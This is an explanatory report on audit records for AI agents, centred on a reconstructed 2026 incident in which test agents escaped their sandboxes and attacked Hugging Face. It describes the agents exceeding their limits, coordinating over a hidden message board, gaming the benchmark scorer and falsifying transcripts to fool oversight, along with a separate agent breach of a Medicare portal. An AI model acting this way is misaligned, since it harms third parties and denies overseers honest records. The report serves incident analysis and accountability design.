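A company can make missing records easier to notice. For example, the gateway could put a sequence number in each payment request. If the payment service received requests 1041, 1042 and 1043 but the company's log has only 1041 and 1043, an auditor knows to ask for the record of 1042. Numbers that exist only in the company's log are less useful, since anyone who can reseal the chain can also renumber it.

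Heartbeat records help with longer gaps. The recorder writes one at a fixed interval, such as every minute, even if the agent is idle. If recording stops for an hour, sixty heartbeats will be missing, so a reviewer can tell the gap from an hour without refunds. The heartbeats should travel by the same route as the other records, because a separate signal that the services were healthy would not have revealed Microsoft's 2024 log failure. Heartbeats won't reveal that someone kept the recorder running but suppressed the record of a single payment.

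The best way to catch a false amount is to compare the company's log with the payment service's. Suppose the company's log for Tuesday shows 212 refunds totalling 18,430, while the payment service's shows 212 totalling 22,030. The counts match but the totals differ by 3,600, so a bookkeeper can look for a refund with a wrong amount that evening instead of discovering it three weeks later. The comparison requires no cryptography, although signatures would stop either side from changing its figures later.

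The payment service's records can't confirm the approval, because the service never received it. The other party to the approval is the worker. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the approver and the specific action. A signed message in which staff-22 approves 400 for order 55310 would be much stronger evidence than the harness's record that he clicked a button. His device would also have to show him the amount being signed. Otherwise, a faulty screen could display 400 while he signed for 4,000.

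Matching one party's log against another's fails if the second party keeps no log or helps with the deception. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their proposed audit architecture doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to record what happened, or of operators who collude across all roles.

### Costs and standards in 2026

Hashing itself takes little time. *AuditWeave* reported 44,600 chained records a second, or about 22 microseconds each, though this was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list in memory. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per record for their full system, far less than the 8.3 milliseconds that AEGIS needed to check a tool call. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per record, mostly because the new format recorded more about each action. About one record in a hundred took much longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the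 system stopped to build and sign a fingerprint.

Signing takes more computation than hashing. Signing used 83% of the processing time in Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which handled 1,750 records a second on 2009 hardware. They estimated that signing only every sixteenth head would raise the rate to 17,000 records a second.

Collecting sealed records from many machines can also be slow. Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent sealed runs from 314 machines to a central service, which lost none of them but accepted only about 62 a second, no matter how many arrived. The slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. He traced the limit to how his software queued work, so a better implementation could probably raise it.

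Cost therefore does little to explain why companies so rarely use these methods. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. Documentation can omit features, but a vendor would have little reason to leave this one out.

Common standards might make adoption easier, since an auditor could use one program to check logs from many vendors. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose combining remote attestation with SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Remote attestation, for which the IETF has already published an architecture, would provide evidence of which software produced a record and in what environment. SCITT began with the problem of tracking where software comes from. Under SCITT, the producer of a record signs a statement and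 sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Others can later use the receipt to check that the statement was registered.

An agent's records contain personal data, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz want companies to be able to register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. The registration still reveals that a conversation took place and when. They advise operators that fear a dishonest transparency service to register with several and check that the services agree. If a record lacks attestation evidence, they want that noted so that an auditor can tell the evidence was unavailable.

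By mid-2026, none of this work on agent records was a finished standard. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's document is an individual proposal from May 2026 that expires on 19 November unless they renew it, and it leaves the detailed record formats to later specifications. It cites version 22 of the SCITT architecture, which was still a working draft, and an early draft of a format for agent conversations. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe another draft at the same organisation, which defines an agent audit log with a hash chain and optional signatures. Because the signatures are optional and the draft includes no outside anchoring, a company could follow it and still delete a day's records without detection.

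## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from records

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the record of a single break-in, but a week passed before either knew that the two parts were connected. A refund company that wants to check its log, by contrast, already knows to ask the payment service for its records.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a short piece of data that proves it got in. Their sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could all install software packages from the same internal server, which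 ran a program called Artifactory, and they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages through that server.

Evidence of the attack ended up in several places:

| Place | Records | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security alerts, the contents of the Artifactory server, the agents' transcripts | What the agents did inside OpenAI, what they wrote to one another and how they reasoned |
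| Hugging Face | Logs from its servers and interfaces | What the intruder did inside Hugging Face |
| A sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal | Logs that the agents left there while using it as a base | Which commands the agents sent to Hugging Face |
| A user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Files that the agents had parked there | Which credentials the agents had collected |
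| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Commands and results that the agents exchanged | Part of the attack, without anyone's permission |

### Three alerts at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory in May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents accessing the internet against the rules.

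On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a systematic search for machines that accept connections) inside the research network. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Agent traffic then grew until it caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had identified. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with a fresh copy of Artifactory.

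OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or understand why communication between agents mattered. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen a message board a month earlier. People had collected the evidence and read it correctly, but it did not reach the leaders who might have kept the tests from resuming. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

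On 8 July, agents in the new runs set up another message board on the fresh server. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and kept their access until 13 July. The next alert OpenAI reports came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. This alert concerned a further intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack because it was investigating this further intrusion.

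### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days before that alert. The company attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system but said it did not know which model the system used.

On 17 July OpenAI, reacting as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. The date is slightly uncertain because Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists the enquiry under 16 July.

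On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the Organization 1 storage account, where the agents had staged stolen data and tools. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had come across the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

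These matches vary in strength. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally left on the public internet, where other intruders could have found them. If the two matching credentials were among these, they would prove little by themselves. The storage account match is weak for a similar reason, because the agents got into the account with a credential that was already public. The hostname is better evidence because it belonged to a particular server inside OpenAI's research network, although an intruder could plant a hostname to mislead. All three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the agents' transcripts later confirmed the connection.

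Hugging Face's investigators may have found the hostname only after 16 July, or they may not have recognized it as the name of an internal server. OpenAI had less excuse for missing the connection, because by 16 July hundreds of its agents had written about attacking Hugging Face in their transcripts and on the message board. A search for "Hugging Face" would probably have found some of these passages, but OpenAI had no alert that gave anyone a reason to search. It publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

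### What Hugging Face recovered

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The list of actions came from the agents' own logs on the outside sandbox at Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while shutting the intruder out. Its investigators worked out which shell commands the entries represented and compared them with the company's records from the affected servers. The sandbox logs could show that an agent had sent a command, and the server records gave independent evidence of what arrived.

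The reconstruction draws on the sandbox logs, so it begins two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. This caused some confusion about how long the break-in had lasted. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The activity it had recovered spanned about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half. A customer deciding which data might have been exposed needs the shorter figure.

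The total of 17,600 actions is a minimum, because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material in them. It also couldn't determine from the logs how the agents had escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes, so the timeline relies on OpenAI's public account for that part. The number of actions can't be used to work out how many agents took part. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" in the singular, but hundreds of agents had been working through the same outside sandbox, which probably made them hard to tell apart.

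Hugging Face used AI for much of the log analysis. It had detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of days and helped it separate real damage from decoy activity. Running the model itself also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

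### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Only OpenAI had records that could show how many agents were involved and what they were trying to achieve. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms let OpenAI set the scope and redact non-public information. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

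The investigators had a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

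The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. Many were several million tokens long. OpenAI had selected most of them with a text search for agents that had used the board. This was a sensible way to find participants, but percentages from this collection describe agents that had already joined an illicit channel, not the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

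Wijk and colleagues used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The check also can't detect activity missing from the transcripts if it never produced a message. But it gives an outsider a rough total against which to measure the transcripts' completeness, which most audits lack.

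Most of the transcripts had small gaps. When a container reset, it wiped the latest part of the agent's transcript, and some other transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. The copy of the board was an incomplete record of the agents' communication, because they also communicated elsewhere on Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' illicit communication on Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

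The order of events was also hard to establish, because the transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions.

Someone might also have altered the copy of the board before the investigators received it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and agents had gained administrator access to the underlying machines by 19 July, so they could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this earlier and fail. They think significant changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little to gain, but can't rule them out.

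Records from before the change of server were even scarcer. The investigators saw only one transcript from that period, although OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July. The transcript came from the first agent believed to have gained administrator access, on 26 June, and showed that agents were already using a message board. For the days between 26 June and 6 July, the investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

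At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Despite extensive records, the investigators don't know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed an approaching deadline. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, which was a reasonable safety measure but meant that the investigators could not rerun it to test this or any other explanation.

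### Transcripts doctored for an imaginary reader

The agents became interested in falsifying transcripts because of faults in the test. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. The test's creators estimate that the specified vulnerability can't lead to the flag in 30% to 40% of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

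Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the software. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", because the flag now appeared in their transcripts. They needed to either remove this evidence or make it look as if they had solved the task properly.

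The agents doctored their transcripts because they expected the scorer to check them, and many attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how that check worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI never ran such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated, contained false entries that showed one command when the machine had run another. For example, one transcript contained a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. No agent seems to have used the technique to fake a whole solution, or to have erased an earlier entry by 13 July.

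Interest in tampering was much more common than success. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed it in their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria came to about 50%. The agents seldom tried to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. The falsifications were much easier to find because the agents often wrote down what they were about to do and why. Investigators can't count on an agent to do this if it expects someone to read its reasoning.

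The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%. The automated search for false entries missed at least one that the investigators had found by other means, and subtler falsifications would be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had learned to falsify its transcript undetectably, they would also have seen cases of intermediate skill, and they saw none. This argument is fair for a technique that agents developed in stages and discussed openly on the board, but weaker for the days after 13 July, which the investigation did not cover and in which agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

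OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The finding and this claim can both be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was written. The transcripts would then have kept their integrity but been false at entry, because the software accurately recorded a false output. However, if OpenAI's monitors received the same transcripts as the investigators, they would have received the false output too, and OpenAI's assurance would be misleading. If they received a different log, OpenAI could show this by comparing that log with the 96 transcripts.

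A separate record of the commands the machine actually ran would have exposed the false outputs. But some agents had gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their container, so they might have been able to tamper with a recorder inside that virtual machine.

### An AI reviewer from the same family

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of it by hand, but much of it was hard to interpret, and they often had to accept the findings without verifying them.

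Some of the errors were ordinary. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More worryingly, the reviewers tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The reviewer that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

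GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators saw no sign that a reviewer lied to them, but they acknowledge they might have missed it. They also worried that reading transcripts of agents cooperating could make a reviewer more inclined to cooperate with those agents. Using a different company's model would have reduced this risk, but not the ordinary errors.

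These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Simple text searches picked out the board's entries and most of the transcripts, so those numbers depend little on a reviewer's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on judgement, because somebody had to decide what counted as taking part. The weaknesses most affect the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. A reviewer that gives agents the benefit of the doubt would tend to reach this conclusion even if it were wrong. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, but its review covered millions of runs, far more than its staff could have read themselves.

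Even so, Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and this seems right. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' mistakes. A practical compromise is to have AI find the relevant passages and people read the original text behind every important conclusion, which the investigators only partly did.

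### Where the accounts agree

The timing of the attack is the best-supported part of this account because the evidence for it comes from separate records. The daily counts in this table are Hugging Face's, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the events on the right come from the records METR and Redwood Research examined.

| Date | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Events in OpenAI's records (UTC) |
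|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the outside sandbox in the morning |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds leaked Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents first read files on a Hugging Face server at about 04:40, and run commands there from about 16:00 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | The remaining agents find that their credentials no longer work |

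Hugging Face's count and traffic on the message board both peaked on 11 July. The sandbox logs and the board are independent of each other, so the match corroborates both. It would be hard to explain if either set of records were badly incomplete or had the wrong dates.

The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. OpenAI gives the same explanation. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When an AI reviewer picked each agent's main motive, it chose interest in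 the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

An agent might download the same dataset for either reason, so Hugging Face's logs can't show which one it had. The agents' chains of thought suggest the reason was the scorer, which makes sense because many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution to steal. But the chains of thought are the agents' own accounts, and an AI reviewer classified them. The investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

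The reports also disagree on a smaller point, the leaked credentials. OpenAI says an agent found 14 of them on 10 July, while METR and Redwood Research describe an agent finding two that worked. Perhaps only two of the 14 were usable, or the accounts describe different moments, but neither report explains the difference.

Only OpenAI has described how it handled the alerts of June and July, which was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI is also the only source for the finding that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Chaos Labs, in a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists 181 "rooted nodes" that joined Hugging Face's internal network. The two figures may refer to different machines. The same summary says that OpenAI reviewed seven billion logs to reconstruct events,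 a review that no outsider has been able to repeat.

The three main accounts are also less independent than they look. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's report drew on work by METR and Redwood Research, which relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. If all three accounts repeat a technical claim, readers should therefore check which of them is based on the underlying record.

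### What outsiders could see

Some evidence was available without the cooperation of either company. The agents had used public datasets on Hugging Face to send commands to the machines they controlled, collect the results, and store stolen data, some of it encrypted. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the research team at the security company HiddenLayer, examines what the agents left on the platform. Investigators can use this material to confirm that particular files existed and where the agents put them, without relying on OpenAI's description of its own transcripts.

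HiddenLayer's analysis is weaker evidence about motive. It also concluded that the agents apparently wanted the solution to the test, but it was published on 31 July, after both companies had given that explanation, so its agreement adds little. The files also don't contain the agents' private reasoning, which led METR and Redwood Research to a different conclusion.

Public traces were more useful for finding activity that the companies' reports had left out. The urlquery scans that Cable and colleagues found begin two months before the first event in OpenAI's report and more than three months before the period that METR and Redwood Research were allowed to study. If the earliest scans came from OpenAI's agents, a history starting in May leaves out earlier agent activity, though the scans are not evidence that agents had begun planning to attack Hugging Face.

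Outsiders have to work quickly, because cleaning up after an attack removes the public evidence. The dataset that carried the agents' commands is no longer public. OpenAI preserved copies of the files in the Organization 1 account, then arranged for the originals to be taken down, which was necessary because they included working credentials. Anyone who wants to check the files now has to ask one of the companies that investigated the attack.

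## How investigators trace an action to a responsible party

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by matching a hostname, a storage account and credentials. This established whose agents had broken in, but not who had permitted their actions or why the agents took them. People call all three "attribution", so one side in a dispute can prove one and appear to have proved the others.

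### Identity, authority and cause

To trace an action to a responsible party, investigators establish which running program or credential performed it (identity), who permitted it and how far the permission went (authority), and what would have had to be different for the harm not to happen (cause).

Suppose that the harness turned 400.0 into 4,000 in the refund case, and that the company had bought the harness from a software vendor:

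| Question | Answer | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Which instance or credential acted? | Run 8f21, using the refund-agent account | The company that runs the agent |
| On whose authority? | staff-22 approved 400, and nobody approved the other 3,600 | The worker, for 400 only |
| What caused the overpayment? | The harness dropped the decimal point | The vendor |

The company's log entry for this payment contains "amount=4000.00" and "approved_by=staff-22". It shows that the worker approved something, but not that he approved 4,000, though a manager could easily read it that way. The person who starts a task also isn't always the one who authorises it. The customer's complaint started this run, but a customer can't authorise the company to spend its own money.

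A loss can also have more than one cause. If the payment gateway had compared the amount paid with the amount approved, it would have stopped the refund despite the faulty harness. Records can show that either fixing the harness or adding this check would have prevented the loss, but which party should have made the change depends on contracts and law.

### Credentials, delegation tokens and trace identifiers

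An investigator can identify an agent most easily if it has its own credential. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a unique identity, a named owner and a record of who approved it, because shared accounts and borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult. An agent with a borrowed token logs in as the employee who launched it, so the log shows only that employee.

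Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to tie the credential to a secret key that the agent's software generates and keeps. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it, but a caller with a key-bound credential must also prove that it has the key, so a copy left in a transcript is useless by itself. They also suggest labeling the caller as an AI agent, so that a service can distinguish it from a program that a person is operating.

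Delegation tokens are evidence of authority. A delegation token is a signed statement that one party allows another to do certain things until a certain time. Suppose the refund agent leaves the payment to a sub-agent, pay-sub, which calls the payment service's refund tool. The chain then joins four parties, the worker (the "user" here), the agent, the sub-agent and the tool, by three links:

```
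       from           to             permission                       expires
T1     staff-22       refund-agent   refund order 55310, up to 400;   15:07
                                     email the customer
T2     refund-agent   pay-sub        refund order 55310, up to 400    14:12
call   pay-sub        refund tool    refund order 55310, 4000.00
```

The agent may pass on only permissions it has, and it should pass on as few as the job needs. The set of actions that T2 allows (P2) must lie within the set that T1 allows (P1), and the call must be one of the actions in P2. Before paying, the tool checks the signatures and expiry times, that the recipient of T1 is the issuer of T2, and that T2 permits the request. A request for 4,000 fails the last check, so the tool refuses it, which saves the company 3,600. An investigator can also tell from the refusal that the amount changed between T2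 and the call.

This works only if the limit comes from a source that the fault can't affect, such as the device the worker uses to sign his approval. If the harness fills in the limit itself and drops the decimal point there too, T1 will permit 4,000 and every check will pass.

Permissions can also change during a run. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose one type of record for each delegation and another for each change in permission, including approvals, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry. Read in order, these records show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. If the worker withdrew his approval at 14:07:30 and the payment went out a second later, an auditor would need the record of the withdrawal to see that the agent had lost its authority. A written policy can't replace these records because it doesn't show which permissions the agent had at the time.

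In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, a request carries the trace ID and a list of everyone who has delegated authority so far, and no one in the chain may remove or reorder the earlier names. The ID and the list can go in the request's access token or in a separate header, so they can pass from one organisation to the next.

However, every service on the route learns something about the others. A shared trace ID lets services link a customer's activity across companies, and the list reveals who took part earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the list at the company's boundary with a code that only the company can look up. Both protect the customer well, but an investigator outside the company then can't follow the chain unless the company keeps the lookup table and shares it.

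### One shared key or one lost identifier

Now suppose that the company gives all its sub-agents the same key for the payment service, or that the sub-agent's software drops the trace ID. The payment service's record will support weaker conclusions:

| What accompanies the request | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| pay-sub's own credential, both tokens, trace ID | Which sub-agent acted, on whose authority and in which run |
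| Own credential and both tokens, no trace ID | Which sub-agent acted and on whose authority; she must find the run by order number, amount and time |
| Shared key and trace ID, no tokens | Probably which run, but not which program acted or with what permission |
| Shared key only | That something with the company's key acted |

If twenty sub-agents share the key, the investigator can't tell from the payment service's log which of them issued the refund. The key also has to permit every refund that any of them might make, so it doesn't show the service that this sub-agent had a limit of 400.

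A trace ID helps an investigator find the right transcript, but it is ordinary text, and any program that has seen it can attach it to another request. It therefore can't replace a missing credential such as a signed token, which she could show as evidence to someone who doubts her.

One missing token can leave a dispute open. If T1 survives but T2 doesn't, the refund agent may have delegated the payment properly and lost the record, in which case the company has a record-keeping problem. Or the sub-agent may have found a key in a shared folder and used it without permission, which would mean the company has an agent acting outside its authority.

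Identifiers also help little when an agent adopts someone else's identity or makes one up. Infosecurity Magazine describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent created fake identities to persuade a human maintainer to accept malicious code into an open-source project.

Investigators can fall back on patterns of behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes how the nonprofit lab Transluce did this with public scans at urlquery. In March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics packed a custom program into a web address after simpler methods had failed. Thousands of requests from mid-April onward used the same technique. They targeted many of the same data sources as a swarm of agents active on collusion.wiki, and they stopped on the same day as the swarm.

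Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but the same trick, targets and stopping date together make a fairly strong case. Transluce was less confident about cruder requests from November 2025, which shared only some of the features. It examined three attempts to probe websites and directly linked two of them to a swarm that OpenAI had confirmed was its own. Even a good match identifies a developer at most, and it can't show which run made a request or what anyone had told the agent to do.

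### Finding the cause among several agents

When several agents work together, the one that takes the harmful action may have acted correctly on the information it received. Suppose an order agent misreads an invoice and reports that the company owes a customer 4,000. A policy agent confirms that the customer qualifies for a refund, and a payment agent pays it. The payment agent's name is on the transfer, but the error came from the order agent, and either of the other two could have caught it.

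Investigators can choose among them by looking for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Here, that step is the order agent's report. This rule helps engineers decide what to repair first, but it assigns no responsibility to a payment agent whose whole purpose was to check the amount.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can find the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with annotations that link each failure to an agent and a step. They compared the answers of three automatic methods with these annotations. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, among the best reasoning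 models at the time, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

The large difference between the two figures is to be expected, because a run usually has many more steps than agents. With four agents and forty steps, a random guess would identify the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5% of the time. A method that finds the right step 14.2% of the time can therefore be much better than chance and still be wrong six times in seven. That might be good enough for deciding which part of a long log to read first, but it is far too unreliable for deciding whom to blame.

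Models have improved much since early 2025, so software may now do better than these figures. In 2026, Nian, Cao and colleagues reported a similar upper figure of 54% for naming the agent with existing methods, but they were testing their own key-based method and were not looking for the best alternative.

### What a replay can test

A replay tests a causal claim by running the recorded task again with one thing changed. To test the harness in the refund case, an engineer takes the payment call, with its amount of 400.0, from the provider's records and feeds it to the version of the harness that was running that day. If that version sends 4,000 again and a corrected version sends 400, she has strong evidence that the harness caused the overpayment.

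An investigator can test the harness without running the model, because the call comes from the record and ordinary software usually does the same thing with the same input. But she needs the exact version of the harness that handled the original call. A company that updates its software every week and keeps no old copies may be unable to repeat a test that would otherwise take ten minutes.

Replaying a model's decision is harder because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model asked for approval of 400 and then ordered a payment of 4,000, an error it makes once in 1,000 runs. If the engineer reruns the task 100 times, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that she won't see the error, and she might then wrongly clear the model.

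If an agent fails 30% of the time, it will succeed in about 70% of reruns even if nobody changes anything, so one success after an investigator corrects a step proves very little. The investigator has to run both versions many times and compare the failure rates. If 30 runs in 100 fail without the correction and five in 100 fail with it, the step probably matters. That still doesn't prove that the step caused the failure under investigation, because that run might have failed even with the correction.

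Some providers let investigators hold the model's random choices constant, which helps them reproduce an output, although small differences in how a busy server does its calculations can still change the result.

The data the agent looked up will also have changed. Order 55310 now has a refund on file, so a fresh lookup will return something different from what the agent saw. The engineer can play back the recorded reply instead, but only while the model makes the same calls as before. If it makes a new call, there is no recorded reply, and she has to invent one or query a live system. In a long run this can happen within a few steps, and from then on the replay no longer reproduces the original events.

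Investigators sometimes cannot rerun an incident because the model or the system it acted on is no longer available. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took a compromised website offline before outsiders could test what another OpenAI agent had done to it.

### The Medicare portal

That website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal model a research task about spending on medicines, and the model ended up with non-public data from the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November:

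| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June UTC) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm a vulnerability and take the portal offline |

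OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The breach was easy to attribute because OpenAI named its own model. There is strong reason to doubt that anyone else would have identified it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had logs, but for 84 days nothing in them led anyone to investigate. Once its staff knew what to look for, they searched the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described.

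OpenAI says it asked for the research but did not authorise what the model did to get it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the task was to find spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Nobody has contradicted this, but the evidence for it is an instruction in OpenAI's own records.

How the agent got in is disputed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent "found a way around those blocks". Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the agent may have just gone where the site directed it. Archived copies of the site's code show that it sent statistics queries to an address that let in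 any visitor as a guest, without a password. Martin also suggested that the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the site had generated on every chart request since at least 2018.

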